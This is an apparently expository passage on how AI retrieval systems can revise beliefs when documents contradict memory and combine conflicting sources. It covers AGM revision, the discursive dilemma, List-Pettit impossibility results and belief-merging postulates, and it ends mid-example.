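Minimal change requires a measure like Dalal's because the AGM postulates permit very large changes. According to the encyclopedia, a rule satisfies them even if it responds to every contradiction by discarding all beliefs except the new claim and its consequences. If a document contradicted its beliefs about the Tarnbeck timetables, a system following that rule would also discard unrelated beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

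Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", so that those with the least explanatory and informational value are given up first. Someone using this ranking would give up a single date before a law of nature. A retrieval system would do better to rank its beliefs by the evidence for them, but a language model's memory doesn't list the reasons for each belief. An example from the encyclopedia shows why those reasons matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Smith's vote only because he expects the party to back the subsidy. When both learn that the party won't back it, Abe still expects Smith's vote and Bob doesn't. Their beliefs were the same beforehand, so no one could have predicted this difference from a list of those beliefs alone.

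### When the new claim should lose

Success is the most controversial of the revision postulates. Dalal, who adopts it, acknowledges that it implies "a complete reliance on the truth of the new information". That reliance is appropriate for a trusted update, such as a company's staff directory correcting an employee's address, but not for an arbitrary web page.

The odds calculation from earlier sections shows the difference. Suppose the model's memory of 1931 has a 90% chance of being right, 1934 is the only alternative, and a page gives 1934. If the page has a reliability of 0.65 and errs independently of memory, the odds on 1931 fall from 9 to about 4.8, still a probability of 83%. If the page's reliability is 0.99, the probability of 1931 falls to 8%. Success would have the system adopt 1934 in both cases.

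If the system succeeds in replacing its belief with what each document says, its answer also depends on reading order. If it reads a page that gives 1931 and then one that gives 1934, it ends up believing 1934, and reversing the order leaves it believing 1931.

Non-prioritised revision drops the guarantee that the new claim wins. In *Credibility Limited Revision*, Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) define a set $C$ of credible claims and revise only by claims in that set:

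$$K\circ p = \begin{cases} K*p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Success then becomes "relative success", which requires the system either to accept the claim or leave its beliefs unchanged. One way to define $C$ is to protect a core of beliefs and refuse any claim that contradicts it, an approach adapted from David Makinson's "screened revision".

Rejecting a whole sentence can discard believable information. Hansson and colleagues consider two claims, that Australia has a living dinosaur and that it has a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. If a page makes both claims in one sentence, credibility-limited revision rejects the sentence and loses the believable claim about the tree. Selective revision first reduces the sentence to an acceptable part, then revises beliefs using only that part. A retrieval system can get much the same effect by splitting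 pages into separate claims.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle option that seems especially useful. The system adopts a highly credible claim and ignores one that isn't credible. If a claim falls in between, it gives up its old belief without adopting the new one. A record office's entry might lead it to replace 1931 with 1934, an unfamiliar local history site might lead it only to stop believing 1931, and an anonymous comment might change nothing.

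These theories, however, don't account for who makes a claim, because $C$ is a set of claims. "The bridge opened in 1934" is either in the set or outside it, whatever the source. A retrieval system would need a different set for each level of reliability, or would have to use the probabilities directly. Merging, a generalisation of revision, can treat the old and new information as equals.

### Mistaken memories and outdated ones

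A document can contradict the model's memory because the memory was always wrong or because the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) call the response revision in the first case and update in the second. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update.

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone reports that the object is a book, the listener should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead reports that a person has since put a book on the table, the listener again comes to believe that there is a book on the table, but should not rule out the magazine, because it may have been there all along.

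Attaching times to beliefs makes the distinction between update and revision explicit. If a model's memory has Ms Hale as Tarnbeck's mayor in 2024 and a 2026 page lists Mr Orr, both can be right. An update keeps Hale as the mayor of 2024, along with any memories of what she did in office. A revision would treat the memory of 2024 as false and put those other memories in doubt. The year the bridge opened can't change, so a conflict over it calls for revision.

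A system should therefore trust its memory less for facts that are more likely to change. Suppose the memory that Hale is mayor was 90% likely to be right two years ago, and the office has a 25% chance of changing hands each year. The probability that Hale is mayor now is about 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 51%. If Orr is the only alternative, a page of reliability 0.65 that names him lowers that probability to 36%. The same page left the bridge's remembered date 83% likely to be right.

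A practical system needs both operations, because what a model remembers about 2024 can be wrong for that year and also out of date in 2026. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II*, also object that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update relies on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

### What models do when a document contradicts them

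Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name and found that question-answering models often still gave the answer they had memorised. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that newer language models readily accepted a contradicting document if it was coherent, but tended to favour their memory when the documents included support for both sides. ClashEval, also from 2024, altered facts such as drug doses and sports records in retrieved text. The six models tested replaced their own correct answer with the false value more than 60% of the time, though less often when the value was far from correct or the model had been confident in its answer.

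It is less clear whether models treat changeable facts differently from stable ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. DynamicQA measured how far a document shifted a model's probabilities and found smaller shifts for changeable facts. MULAN measured how often the model's answer changed and found more changes for changeable facts. The two results may be compatible, because a small shift in probabilities could still change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

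Newer tests have better controls. WikiRecentChanges, by Wallat and colleagues (2026), pairs facts that changed with facts that stayed the same. *ViAdminShift*, which uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes local units that the reform did not change. Such controls can show whether a model has learned which facts changed or has just become more likely to override its memory. *When Facts Change*, by Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), points out that many benchmarks use popular, easily memorised subjects from Wikidata, which probably makes models look better at handling changed facts than they would be on obscure subjects, such as a small town's mayor.

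### Two methods that use the model's confidence

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, try to help a model choose between memory and a document. Their method, Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), calculates three numbers before the model answers:

1. Semantic similarity measures whether the question and the passage are about the same thing. Ye and colleagues train an encoder, the kind of network that produces embeddings, to place a statement near its paraphrases and its contradictions and far from unrelated statements.
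2. Factual consistency uses a second encoder, which they train to place a statement near its paraphrases only. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" should then score high on the first measure and low on the second, which is the pattern of a conflict.
3. Self-answerability estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory.

A small network converts the three numbers into a form the model can process and places them before the prompt, along with 20 trainable "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model processes like words. Training adjusts only these additions, which amount to 0.3% of the model's size.

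The second signal is puzzling because its published formula compares the passage with the question, and a question like "When did the bridge open?" contains no date for a passage to contradict. The encoder may have learned some general cues to false statements, but the formula doesn't directly compare the passage with the model's remembered answer.

Ye and colleagues report that TCR cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct memories by 29.3 percentage points, but their detailed results don't support this figure. The override score, which they label as better when lower, is 36.6 to 43.0 points higher with TCR than with a plain prompt in all six comparisons. The label may be reversed, since they elsewhere treat a drop in this score as a loss, but none of the six differences is 29.3 points in either direction. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, the top Google result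 was the only document. TCR answered 54.8% of questions correctly using Llama-3-8B, compared with 51.2% for the best rival method. Its lead was 3.4 points with Qwen3-8B and only 0.2 with Llama-3-13B.

The models switched from their remembered answer to the document's about 42% of the time when self-answerability was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues turn this into a rule that a model should trust its memory above 0.7 and otherwise examine the document. But the switching rate doesn't measure whether the models were right to switch. The rule is riskiest for facts that change, because a model can be very confident about a mayor who has since left office.

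Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, use the model's uncertainty to reach nearly the opposite decision. Their system breaks the retrieved text into a graph of facts and picks out chains of facts relevant to the question. It then measures the entropy of the model's answer, which is low when the model strongly favours particular words and high when it is torn between several. For each chain, the system calculates

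$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with the chain}} - H_{\text{from memory alone}}$$

If the chain raises the entropy by more than a set threshold, the system takes this as a sign that the chain contradicts memory, labels it "corrective", and has the model answer from the corrective chains. The system therefore favors a document over memory when the document makes the model less certain. The test could miss a conflict if the model fully adopts the document's answer, because the model may then be as certain of the new answer as it was of the old one.

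With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy across four datasets was 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary retrieval and 18.6% for memory alone. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model resists false documents, because the tests largely reward following the text. FaithEval, for example, includes deliberately false passages. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% from memory in the version without conflicts and 11.2% in the version with them, which suggests that the expected answers in the second version contradicted its memory. The most relevant result for outdated memory is on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, where accuracy rose from 67.3% with ordinary retrieval to 85.0%.

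*TruthfulRAG* in effect assumes that retrieval succeeded, while TCR's rule lets the model reject the document when it is confident in its memory. The choice between these policies should depend on who wrote the document and how likely the fact is to have changed, but neither method takes these into account.

### Whether to tell the reader

Suppose the model remembers a date as 1931 and the only page it finds gives 1934. One reason to mention both dates is that the page may be wrong, and the model's memory may reflect many documents that the search missed. If the model answers only "1934", the reader has no reason to check. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found that models usually leave such conflicts out of their answers.

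The main argument against mentioning the conflict is that the reader can't check the model's memory. "The model's training suggests 1931" has no author, date or link, and a model can write the same sentence about a year it has made up. Mentioning the conflict would also cast doubt on correct, current pages whenever a fact had changed since training. If a user asks who the mayor is, for example, giving the remembered name alongside the current one would often be false balance.

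A second search can often resolve the conflict. The system can search for evidence of each date separately so that the remembered date doesn't bias the results. If it finds a page that gives 1931, the answer can cite that page, and the reader can compare the two documents. If it finds nothing and the fact changes over time, the answer should follow the retrieved document and give that document's date.

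The difficult case is when the model confidently remembers an unchanging fact but can't find a source for it. Leaving the remembered fact out is reasonable if the retrieved page is highly reliable or a wrong answer would do little harm. If a mistake would be seriously harmful, as with a drug dose, it seems better to mention the remembered figure briefly, as long as the model says that it is unsourced and recommends checking it before use.

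## Why voting claim by claim can produce an incoherent answer

The calculations so far have dealt with one claim at a time, such as the year a bridge opened, but many questions depend on several logically connected claims. A system that settles each claim separately can contradict itself, even if every source is internally consistent.

Suppose a chemical tank in Tarnbeck leaked, and a user asks an AI system whether the company that runs the tank is liable. The system finds three accident reports. According to all three, the company is liable if and only if a valve was faulty and the alarm was off, but their accounts of the facts differ.

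| | $p$: the valve was faulty | $q$: the alarm was off | $r$: the company is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report B | Yes | No | No |
| Report C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system takes a majority vote on each claim, it will answer that the valve was faulty, the alarm was off and the company is not liable. This answer matches none of the three reports and breaks a rule they all share.

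The system could avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer claims, but then the answer depends on which it chooses. It finds the company liable if it votes on $p$ and $q$ and works out $r$ from the results, but not liable, by two reports to one, if it votes on $r$ alone.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Philip Pettit later called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to form connected judgments. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote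 against the sacrifice, even though each condition has majority support.

The dilemma needs at least three claims that can't all be true together, although any two of them can. Logicians call such a set minimally inconsistent, and in the accident example it is {$p$, $q$, not $r$}. Majority voting can't produce a contradiction when claims conflict only in pairs, because any two majorities share at least one source, and that source would have to contradict itself. Three majorities may have no source in common, so the vote can accept three incompatible claims even when every source is consistent.

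If each of three reports' verdicts on $p$ and $q$ were an independent coin toss, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. A system could therefore pass many tests before anyone noticed the problem.

### A theorem about every rule of this kind

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. In their theory, an agenda is the set of claims to judge, together with their negations. A source's judgment set contains the claims on the agenda that it accepts. An aggregation rule $F$ combines the sources' judgment sets $J_1, \dots, J_n$ into one, which here is the system's answer. The theorem concerns six conditions.

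| Condition | What it requires | Demand on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | $F$ gives a result for every combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets | Handle any set of sources that are each consistent |
| Anonymity | Exchanging judgment sets between sources does not change the result | Treat all sources equally |
| Systematicity | The result for a claim depends only on which sources accept it, in the same way for every claim and every combination | Use the same claim-by-claim rule throughout |
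| Completeness | The result includes each claim or its negation | Answer every question |
| Consistency | The result never includes both a claim and its negation | Don't contradict yourself |
| Deductive closure | The result includes every claim on the agenda that follows from the accepted ones | Accept the consequences of what you assert |

Systematicity is the strongest of these. Let $J_i(\varphi)$ be 1 if source $i$ accepts the claim $\varphi$ and 0 if it does not. Systematicity then requires a single function $f$ such that, for every claim on the agenda,

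$$\varphi \in F(J_1,\dots,J_n) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f\big(J_1(\varphi),\dots,J_n(\varphi)\big)=1$$

The theorem states that if there are at least two sources and the agenda contains $p$, $q$ and "$p$ and $q$", no rule meets all six conditions. In the accident example, $r$ takes the place of "$p$ and $q$".

Under systematicity and anonymity, whether the system accepts a claim can depend only on how many sources accept it. Two of the three sources accept $p$, two accept $q$ and two accept "not $r$", so the system must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because $p$ and $q$ imply $r$. If it accepts none, it must accept "not $p$", "not $q$" and $r$ to satisfy completeness, and it contradicts itself again, because $r$ implies $p$.

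The same argument works for any larger odd number of sources. The extra sources can be added in pairs, with one accepting $p$, $q$ and $r$ and the other rejecting all three. Each pair adds one supporter to each of $p$, $q$ and "not $r$", so the three claims still have equal support. An even number of sources can be split, with half accepting $r$ and half rejecting it. The system must then accept both $r$ and "not $r$", which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

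The proof doesn't rely on majorities, so the theorem also covers a rule that accepts a claim when two thirds of the sources accept it, or when any source does. Real pages are seldom complete, but the theorem still applies because a rule that can handle pages with gaps must also handle pages without them.

### Stronger results and the questions they cover

Giving up equal treatment of sources, a condition called anonymity, gains very little. Pauly and van Hees (2006) proved in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* that dropping anonymity while keeping the other conditions leaves only dictatorships, which are rules under which the answer always repeats one particular source, whatever the others contain.

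Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, extended this to a much wider class of agendas, which they call minimally connected. Such an agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of at least three claims, and a minimally inconsistent set that negating an even number of its members makes consistent. The accident agenda meets both conditions, since negating $p$ and $q$ turns {$p$, $q$, not $r$} into {not $p$, not $q$, not $r$}, which is consistent. On these agendas, the only possible rules are dictatorships and inverse dictatorships, in which the answer denies everything that one source accepts.

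A system might relax systematicity to independence. The result for each claim then still depends only on which sources accept that claim, but some claims can face a stricter test than others. Dietrich and List proved that even then, only dictatorships remain if the system must accept whatever all the sources accept and the agenda is also path-connected. In a path-connected agenda, a chain of implications leads from any claim to any other, and each step can use other claims from the agenda as premises. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman independently showed that, with three or more sources, these agenda conditions are exactly the ones that force dictatorship.

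Suppose one review ranks three laptops in the order X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three reviews prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a system that votes on each pair gets a cycle instead of a ranking. Rankings are path-connected, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem about voting, in the version where rankings have no ties, follows from Dietrich and List's result.

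The accident agenda is not path-connected, because no chain leads from a denial to an affirmation. A rule can satisfy independence on this agenda without having a dictator. One such rule is to accept $p$, $q$ or $r$ only if every source accepts it, and otherwise to accept its negation. The rule is consistent because all the sources accept $r$ exactly when they all accept both $p$ and $q$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mistakenly gives an agenda of the same form as an example where independence leaves only dictatorships.

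The rule would still be a bad one for an AI system. Given the three accident reports, a system using it would report that the valve was sound and the alarm was on, although two of the three reports contradict each statement. The rule violates systematicity because it makes a denial much easier to accept than an affirmation.

### Weighting the sources or judging the premises first

A system needs a way out of the dilemma only when its sources produce one. It can vote on every claim and keep the results if they are consistent. With an odd number of sources, the results are always consistent if the sources can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those accepting it are all on one side of those rejecting it. The majority then agrees with the middle source on every claim. The accident reports can't be arranged this way. Report A would have to be at one end, because it alone accepts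 $r$, but B and C would both have to be next to it.

Giving more weight to reliable reports may not remove the contradiction, because a weighted vote on every claim still satisfies systematicity. Suppose Report A has a weight of 3 and the others have 2 each. A and B carry $p$ by 5 to 2, A and C carry $q$ by 5 to 2, and B and C defeat $r$ by 4 to 3. The contradiction disappears only if one report outweighs the other two combined, and then the answer just repeats that report.

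Deferring to one source is sometimes reasonable, since one report with a reliability of 0.9 outweighs two independent reports of 0.65. But the system would then ignore the two weaker reports even on a point where their sources had better access to the evidence. List and Pettit mention a milder arrangement, in which the favoured source decides only when the group's judgments would otherwise conflict.

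Judging the premises first means voting on $p$ and $q$ and deriving $r$. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) calls a more general version of this a sequential priority rule. The system puts the claims in order and votes on each one unless the earlier results already settle it. The answer is always consistent, but it can depend on the order.

| Order | Results of voting | What follows | Final answer |
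|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, $q$, $r$ | $p$, $q$ | $r$ | Faulty valve, alarm off, liable |
| $p$, $r$, $q$ | $p$, not $r$ | Not $q$ | Faulty valve, alarm on, not liable |
| $q$, $r$, $p$ | $q$, not $r$ | Not $p$ | Sound valve, alarm off, not liable |

The three answers are the views of Reports A, B and C, so choosing the order here amounts to choosing a report.

For a question of liability, a system has good reason to start with $p$ and $q$. The report authors' views on $r$ follow entirely from their views on the valve and the alarm, so counting the votes on $r$ adds no evidence. This would change if $r$ were "the tank overflowed" and the authors had separately inspected the ground around it. A system could then reasonably start from the dry ground and conclude that the valve or the alarm must have been working. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims to treat as premises,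 and that logic alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

Judging the premises first also gives sources an incentive to misreport. If Report C's writer wanted to protect the company, falsely stating that the alarm was on would defeat $q$ and therefore $r$. According to List, a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity (extra support for a claim never causes the system to reject it). Any rule that avoids the dilemma by giving up independence is therefore open to manipulation, which is a serious drawback on the web, where a company can publish its own account of an accident.

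### Requiring a supermajority or leaving claims open

A system can also demand more than a simple majority. Let $k$ be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. The accepted claims are always consistent if each one has the support of more than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the sources. In the accident example $k$ is 3, so the threshold is two thirds. If more than two thirds of the sources accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject any one of them. The three groups of objectors therefore can't include every source, and at least one source must accept all three claims. Since each source is consistent, the three claims must be consistent too.

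In List and Pettit's original version of this result, $k$ was the number of claims under vote, so an agenda of twenty claims would require more than 95% support. In the later version, which List describes, the threshold is only two thirds if no minimally inconsistent set has more than three members. The employees' decision about pay has a minimally inconsistent set of four, so its threshold is three quarters.

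With only three reports, a threshold of "more than two thirds" requires all three to agree, so the system could say nothing about the valve, the alarm or the company's liability. More reports help, but then the system may assert some claims without their consequences. Suppose that seven of ten reports accept $p$, seven accept $q$, and four accept both. The system would assert that the valve was faulty ($p$) and the alarm was off ($q$) but stay silent about liability ($r$). If it added the consequence, it would assert $r$ even though six of the ten reports reject it.

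Letting an AI system decline to answer removes the requirement of completeness, which Gärdenfors criticised as a "strong and unnatural assumption", but it leaves little choice of voting rule if the system must still accept the logical consequences of what it asserts. *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (Gärdenfors 2006) shows that, under fairly natural conditions, the only rules left are oligarchies, where a fixed group of sources decides.

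Dietrich and List (2006) strengthened this result in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, proving that the system must assert exactly the claims that every member of the oligarchy accepts. If the system also treats all sources equally, every source belongs to the oligarchy. So a system that treats its sources equally, applies the same rule to each claim separately, and accepts the consequences of its claims can assert only what all its sources assert.

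The accident reports show why a lower threshold fails. Suppose the system accepted any claim that two of the three reports supported. It would accept $p$ and $q$, so it would have to accept $r$, which only Report A supports. Since the same rule applies to every claim, one report would then be enough for any claim. But if one report supported only $p$ and another supported only $q$, the system would accept both and again have to accept $r$, which no report supported.

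Requiring unanimity lets any single page block a claim. If 99 reports stated that the valve was faulty and one spam page denied it, the system could not report the fault. Dietrich and List also extended their theorem to sources that leave some claims open, and there a page can block a claim just by not mentioning it. A page that describes only the valve would stop the system from asserting anything about the alarm, even if every other page agreed.

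A useful search system can't work this way, so it has to give up one of the other conditions. List considers independence the most promising one to relax. Relaxing it lets a system judge the premises first or use distance-based merging, which chooses the consistent answer closest to the sources' views as a whole.

### A consistent answer can still be false

The theorems concern consistency and do not show which answer is true. If all three reports had copied the same mistake, the system could repeat it without contradicting itself.

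Even a sensible procedure, such as voting on the premises, can give a consistent answer that is probably wrong. Suppose each report has a reliability of 0.65 on the valve and on the alarm, all errors are independent, and $p$ and $q$ are independent with prior probabilities of 50%. If two reports support each claim and one opposes it, $p$ and $q$ each have a probability of 65%. The probability that both are true is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so the company probably isn't liable, but voting on the premises would find it liable.

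With a reliability of 0.9, $p$ and $q$ would each have a probability of 90%, and the company would be liable with a probability of 81%. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes could distinguish them. Deriving liability from the valve and the alarm is right, but rounding each probability up to "yes" first discards the doubt about both.

### Attributing the claims to their sources

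A system could describe the reports instead of asserting $p$, $q$ or $r$ itself: "Two of the three reports say the valve was faulty, two say the alarm was off, and one finds the company liable." If the system has read the reports correctly, these statements can't conflict, even if one report contradicts itself, because they are all true of the same documents.

Pauly (2007), in *Axiomatizing collective judgment sets in a minimal logical language*, studied a formal language with an operator that marks a claim as accepted by the group. The operator's axioms depend on whether acceptance means a majority, a consensus or the view of a dictator. A majority can accept $p$ and a majority can accept $q$ without a majority accepting both, which cannot happen when acceptance requires everyone to agree.

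Attribution therefore escapes the theorem, but only by giving up completeness. The user asked whether the company is liable, and the system has only described what the reports contain. A reader who believes the majority on each point will reach the same contradiction the system avoided. An AI agent that has to decide whether to file a claim for damages can't stop at attribution either.

Reporting only the count for each claim can also hide which claims each report accepts together. If the system says that two of the three reports accept $p$ and two accept $q$, the user can't rule out that two reports accept both and the third accepts neither, in which case a majority would find the company liable. The answer should therefore keep each report's findings together: "Report A finds that both failed, Report B blames only the valve, and Report C blames only the alarm."

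### Whether hedged claims escape

Whether hedging avoids the dilemma depends on how the hedged claims are connected. Suppose the system takes a majority vote of the reports on whether each fact is certain, and on whether both are. "The valve was certainly faulty" and "the alarm was certainly off" together imply that both facts are certain. If Report A states both facts as certain, B only the first and C only the second, each claim wins two votes to one, but the claim that both are certain loses by the same margin. This is the same contradiction as before.

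In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) looked for an impossibility result for modal claims, which are about what must or may be true. The agenda in their main example is built from one basic claim, $p$, by repeatedly applying the operator □, which means "necessarily". It contains □$p$, □□$p$ and so on, together with their negations.

The meaning of these claims depends on a frame, a map of possible situations that shows which ones are reachable from which. Nagai and Ono used a starting point linked to a ring of situations. Their conditions allow, for example, a ring of ten situations numbered 0 to 9. The starting point leads to situations 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each situation on the ring leads to the one three places ahead. The claims then have these meanings:

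- □$p$ means that $p$ is true in situations 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- □□□□$p$ means that $p$ is true in situations 9, 0, 1 and 2.
- □□□□□$p$ means that $p$ is true in situations 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The last two claims together imply □$p$, but neither does so alone. They are connected to it as the valve and the alarm are to liability. Similar links run around the whole ring, so the agenda is path-connected. Nagai and Ono proved that only dictatorships remain if the system must accept whatever all the sources accept and treat each claim and its negation alike. They also showed that a computer can run a sequential majority rule efficiently on these frames, but that rule does not satisfy independence.

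The result shows that modal wording alone does not prevent an incoherent answer, because hedged claims can still imply one another. It has little bearing on everyday caution, though, since hardly anyone hedges by stacking up five "necessarily"s.

Two claims can each be probable, in the sense of "more likely than not", without it being probable that both are true. With reports of reliability 0.65, the system can state that the valve was probably faulty (65%), the alarm was probably off (65%) and the company is probably not liable (a 42% chance that it is). These are the same three verdicts as in the original majority vote, but they no longer contradict each other. There are also impossibility results for combining probabilities, but they don't make these three figures inconsistent. The answer should include the figure for liability, because a reader who sees only the first two may well conclude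 that the company is probably liable.

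## Merging conflicting accounts into one consistent account

Belief merging compares whole accounts, which avoids the inconsistent verdicts that voting on each claim separately can produce. The system considers every complete account it could give, discards those that break a known rule, and keeps the ones that disagree least with the sources. The verdict on each claim then depends on the other claims too, so merging does not satisfy independence.

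The theory uses four terms:

- A belief base, $K$, is the set of claims that one source makes. It can leave some questions open.
- A profile, $E$, is the collection of all the sources' bases. If two sources make identical claims, the profile includes both bases.
- Integrity constraints, $\mu$, are conditions that the result must satisfy whatever the sources contain.
- A possible world, $\omega$, makes every basic claim either true or false.

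The usual measure of disagreement between two worlds is the Hamming distance, the number of basic claims on which they differ. The distance from a world to a source is the distance to the nearest world that the source allows, so a page that never mentions the alarm can't disagree with a world about the alarm. A merging operator, $\Delta$, selects the worlds that satisfy $\mu$ and have the smallest value of

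$$f\big(d(\omega,K_1),\dots,d(\omega,K_n)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance and $f$ combines the $n$ distances into one score. The simplest choice for $f$ is the sum.

### The accident reports again

The three accident reports share the rule that the company is liable if and only if the valve was faulty and the alarm was off. That rule is the constraint, and four of the eight possible worlds satisfy it.

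| World | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve faulty, alarm off, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Valve faulty, alarm on, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Valve sound, alarm off, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Valve sound, alarm on, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority verdict is that both devices failed but the company is not liable. It would score only 3, but the constraint excludes it. The three worlds that tie at 4 are the positions of Reports A, B and C. The merged base contains only what is true in all three, which is that the valve was faulty, the alarm was off, or both. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether the company is liable.

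The tie depends on counting liability as a separate disagreement. Reports A and B disagree about liability only because they disagree about the alarm, yet the Hamming distance counts both disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Duddy and Piggins, who would instead count the fewest logically coherent changes that turn one account into the other. For these reports, this means counting only disagreements about the valve and the alarm. The totals are then 2 if both devices failed, 3 if only one did and 4 if neither did. The company is therefore liable in the merged account, although two of the three reports deny it.

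Leaving liability out of the count seems right, because the authors' views on it add no evidence. Probability theory also supports the result if the four worlds start out equally likely and each report has a reliability of 0.65 on each device, with independent errors. Each disagreement then divides a world's probability by 1.86, so the world with the smallest total is the most probable, but it can still be improbable. As calculated earlier, the chance that the company is liable is only 42% on these assumptions.

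### The postulates

*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) lists nine postulates for merging under integrity constraints. In the table, $\models$ means "implies", $\equiv$ means "is equivalent to", $\bigwedge E$ means all the sources' claims together, and $\sqcup$ joins two profiles without removing duplicates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | $\Delta_\mu(E) \models \mu$ | The result satisfies the constraints |
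| IC1 | If $\mu$ is consistent, so is $\Delta_\mu(E)$ | Consistent constraints give a consistent result |
| IC2 | If $\bigwedge E \land \mu$ is consistent, then $\Delta_\mu(E) \equiv \bigwedge E \land \mu$ | If nothing conflicts, keep everything |
| IC3 | If $E_1 \equiv E_2$ and $\mu_1 \equiv \mu_2$, then $\Delta_{\mu_1}(E_1) \equiv \Delta_{\mu_2}(E_2)$ | Wording makes no difference |
| IC4 | If $K_1 \models \mu$ and $K_2 \models \mu$, then $\Delta_\mu(\{K_1,K_2\})$ is consistent with $K_1$ exactly when it is consistent with $K_2$ | A merge of two sources does not favour one of them |
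| IC5 | $\Delta_\mu(E_1) \land \Delta_\mu(E_2) \models \Delta_\mu(E_1 \sqcup E_2)$ | A world that two groups both select stays selected when they join |
| IC6 | If $\Delta_\mu(E_1) \land \Delta_\mu(E_2)$ is consistent, then $\Delta_\mu(E_1 \sqcup E_2) \models \Delta_\mu(E_1) \land \Delta_\mu(E_2)$ | If there are such worlds, the joint group selects no others |
| IC7 | $\Delta_{\mu_1}(E) \land \mu_2 \models \Delta_{\mu_1 \land \mu_2}(E)$ | A selected world stays selected under a stricter constraint that it satisfies |
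| IC8 | If $\Delta_{\mu_1}(E) \land \mu_2$ is consistent, then $\Delta_{\mu_1 \land \mu_2}(E) \models \Delta_{\mu_1}(E)$ | If any selected world survives, the stricter constraint brings in no new ones |

Minimising the sum of distances satisfies all nine postulates, whichever distance the system uses. The postulates still leave many choices undecided. IC3 makes a page's wording irrelevant, but the choice of basic claims can still change the result. Both treatments of the accident reports, with and without liability as a basic claim, satisfy every postulate but give different answers.

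IC2 allows a merge to reach conclusions that no single source contains. If one page dates the Tarnbeck bridge to the year after the flood and another dates the flood to 1930, the merged account dates the bridge to 1931, though neither page gives that year. This is ordinary inference, since the date must be right if both pages are.

### Majority and arbitration

Majority operators satisfy a further postulate:

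$$\text{For some } n,\quad \Delta_\mu(E_1 \sqcup E_2^{\,n}) \models \Delta_\mu(E_2)$$

Here $E_2^{\,n}$ is the profile $E_2$ repeated $n$ times, so any group's view prevails if it appears often enough. Minimising the sum has this property, which is another reason to remove copied pages before merging.

Arbitration operators instead try not to leave any source far from the result. They satisfy this condition, in which $<$ means "is closer to" the source or pair in the subscript and $\simeq$ means "is equally close to" it:

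$$\text{If } \omega <_{K_1} \omega',\ \ \omega <_{K_2} \omega'' \ \text{ and } \ \omega' \simeq_{K_1 \sqcup K_2} \omega'',\ \text{ then } \omega <_{K_1 \sqcup K_2} \omega'$$

Suppose world A is closer than world B to the first source, and closer than world C to the second source. If B and C are equally close to the two sources as a pair, A must be closer to the pair than B and C are. The standard arbitration operator, leximax, sorts each world's distances to the sources from largest to smallest. It compares the largest distances first and moves to the next only to break a tie. Comparing only the largest distances is not enough, because that rule fails some of the merging postulates (Pigozzi 2021, *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*).

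Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of four flat owners considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three, one wants nothing built, and the fourth wants the court and the car park without a rent increase. Minimising the sum of the owners' distances from the result means building everything, which leaves the owner who wanted nothing at the maximum distance of 4. Leximax selects either the court or the car park, and no owner is further than 2 from the result.

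This is a fair compromise between wishes, but the same method can go badly wrong with facts. Suppose three of four accident reports state that the valve was faulty and the alarm was off, and the fourth denies both. Counting disagreements on the two devices gives these distances.

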